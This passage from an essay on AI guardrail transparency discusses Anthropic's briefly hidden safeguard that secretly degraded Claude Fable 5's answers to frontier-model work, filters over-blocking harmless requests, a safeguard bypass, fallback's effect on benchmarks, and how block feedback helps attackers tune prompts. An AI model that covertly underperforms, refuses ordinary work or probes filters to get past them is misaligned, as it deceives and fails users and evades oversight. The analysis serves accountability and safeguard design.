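In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The rerouting was meant to improve answers to difficult messages, whereas Anthropic's fallback withholds an ability. ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked.

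Telling users about a change only when they ask is a weaker form of disclosure than a notice, because they have to suspect the change first. But a banner announcing that a classifier has detected distress could upset someone who is already struggling. A small label with the model's name would avoid that problem and still let users know why the tone had changed.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

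When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its launch announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic would tell users each time. It expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The model's system card, a document about its safety and abilities, described a fourth safeguard that worked differently. Fable 5 would still answer the affected requests, but less well, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". It applied to requests for help with building the most advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips or the software that trains a model across many machines. Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but Willison (2026) preserves the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

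The passage listed three possible methods. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model processed it, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trained weights to the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

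A weakened answer is harder to deal with than a refusal because it may look normal. An engineer who received flawed code this way could spend days looking for the fault in their own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic doesn't report such failures in the version it launched, but it also gives no example of a weakened answer.

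#### What the critics objected to

Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, and their complaints fall into two groups.

Some objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models without being told. In his Interconnects post, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though he found them frustrating. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

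Others objected to the restriction itself, so notifying users would not address their complaints. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own research, so the policy would widen its lead without slowing the most advanced work. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, feared that the restriction would hamper people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

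Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared academic researchers couldn't benchmark the model. If testers don't know which answers the provider has weakened, a low score could result from either a poor model or an active safeguard.

#### What Anthropic changed

On the evening of 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests about building language models would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as with the other safeguards, and that the API would return a reason. It kept the restriction but apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card on 11 June. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

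The same post reproduces most of Anthropic's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust. Making it robust takes time, and Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly. A hidden safeguard can also cover a narrower set of requests, so it will catch fewer harmless ones.

This is a reasonable argument about the number of false positives, and Anthropic did warn that users might see more of them as it refined its classifiers. But a hidden mistake does more damage than a visible one. The person affected doesn't know to rephrase the request or use another model, and can't report the error, so Anthropic loses a way to count its mistakes. Everyone else who gets a bad answer also has reason to wonder whether it was deliberate, even though the safeguard affects very few of them. Secrecy is probably least effective against a well-funded competitor, who can compare Fable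 5's answers with those of other models and notice the gap.

Anthropic has given several reasons for keeping the restriction. In the system card, it says it is concerned about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson who also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. Anthropic's developer documentation cites only the company's commercial terms, which forbid customers from building competing models. These reasons are compatible, but a user who receives the code "frontier_llm" can't tell which applies.

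#### Later changes to the safeguards

The visible classifiers also caused problems. When Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch, the question was sent to a weaker model. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions at first so it could release the model sooner for everything else.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The company restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

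Some of these false alarms are intentional, according to that announcement. Anthropic sets the boundary so that the classifier also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material from this band. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user whose request falls within the margin sees a notice about cybersecurity, even though Anthropic would consider the request very unlikely to be dangerous.

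In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now usually get through, while questions about virology and drug design still go to Opus 5. The 85% figure covers both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

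Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and said it had about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than version 5.1 in early testing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Organisations that need the blocked abilities for legitimate work can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

#### Fallback and benchmark scores

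Even visible fallback makes a model harder to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, a classifier interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of those attempts, so the score reflects the work of both models.

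| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (same model, fewer safeguards) | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

This table is useful to a bank choosing a model because it shows how the whole service did on these tasks. But the bank's own fallback rate might be 1% or 40%, depending on its work, and the score would change with that rate. The bank can measure the rate only because the switch is visible.

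### How much to reveal about a block

Explaining why a guardrail blocked a request helps honest users fix the problem. A medical physicist whose request is blocked for containing the word "nuclear" can rephrase it, pick another model or report the error if he knows what triggered the filter, but otherwise he has to guess. The same information helps attackers, who can change one phrase at a time until the request gets through.

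Attackers learn something from any visible block, so the practical choice is how much more to tell them. An exact score would be especially useful to them. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores 0.70 or more. An attacker who sees the score fall from 0.74 to 0.71 between attempts knows that the change helped, but one who sees only "blocked" both times can't tell which attempt came closer to passing.

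In the RoboGuard tests described earlier, learning whether the guardrail had blocked each attempt helped attackers almost not at all, and having its constraints helped them slightly more, though the differences came to only a few trials. Uber's guardrail also blocked a smaller share of attacks when the most capable attacking model had the full list of permitted requests. Both results suggest that publishing the detailed rules weakens security more than disclosing that a request was blocked, though neither experiment tested a message that names only the category.

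As a compromise, Anthropic names the category that a guardrail acted on but not the words that triggered it. Someone who asks about malware learns almost nothing from the code "cyber", since the subject of the request was obvious, but a physicist who asks about MRI scans and gets "bio" can tell that the filter made a mistake.

The category is less helpful when the cause lies outside the user's message. The employee with the phishing email learns that something looked like a cyberattack, but not whether it was the email, an earlier attachment or a web page the model found. The service could also name the source, such as "a file you uploaded", without quoting the passage. This would help attackers a little too, but they can already test one file at a time by removing files and trying again.

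The bank doesn't have to pass the provider's code on to its customers. If a threat filter blocks "He says he'll break my legs if I don't pay him by Friday", a category name is of little use to the customer. The app could reply, "We couldn't process this message because it seems to contain a threat. If someone is threatening you, call our fraud team at [number]." This reply reveals no more than the category name does, and it tells a frightened customer whom to call.

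### Appeals and verification

None of Anthropic's complaint routes reverses a block immediately. App users can send feedback, and developers can give the support team a request number. These reports may improve the classifier later, but the user needs an answer now. For most people, falling back to a second model is therefore more useful than an appeal, provided that model is good enough for the task.

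People whose ordinary work keeps triggering a classifier need a lasting exemption. Anthropic runs one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, in which approved organisations get access with fewer restrictions. Knowing who sent a request can settle whether to allow it when the text alone is not enough. But the life sciences programme is for organisations, so a student or an independent researcher may have no comparable way to get access.

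The bank's customers can't use any of these programmes to challenge a block in the bank's app. They have to complain to the bank, which can correct its own guardrails but can only report a mistake in the provider's. To tell which guardrail acted, the bank should log the provider's code along with its own rule.

### Alerts to parents

Sometimes a guardrail leads the provider to alert someone other than the user or developer. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, it said it would alert parents if its systems detected possible self-harm and a small team of reviewers then found signs of acute distress. The alerts would go out by email, text message and phone notification unless the parents had opted out.

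The review matters because serious cases are rare. Suppose a service has 100,000 linked teenage accounts and 20 of the teenagers are in acute distress in a given month. A classifier that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Reviewers could remove many of the false alerts, but only by reading the teenagers' private conversations.

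A false alert to a parent is harder to undo than a wrongly blocked message, because it may reveal that a child has been writing about their sexuality or about violence at home. A missed alert can result in a death, so a service may reasonably accept quite a few false ones. The service should tell teenagers in advance that alerts exist and what can trigger them, even though some may then avoid those subjects.

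### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty doesn't require providers to tell people that a guardrail has blocked their message or that a weaker model has answered it. The bank could meet it with one line at the top of the chat and still switch models without telling anyone.

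Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a hosting service to give a statement of reasons when it restricts a user's content for breaking the law or the service's terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. But the Act defines hosting as storing user-provided information at the user's request. A chat assistant that declines to write an answer has arguably not removed anything the user stored with it, so the duty may not apply. The case for a statement of reasons is stronger if the provider takes down a conversation the user has shared publicly or suspends the user's account.
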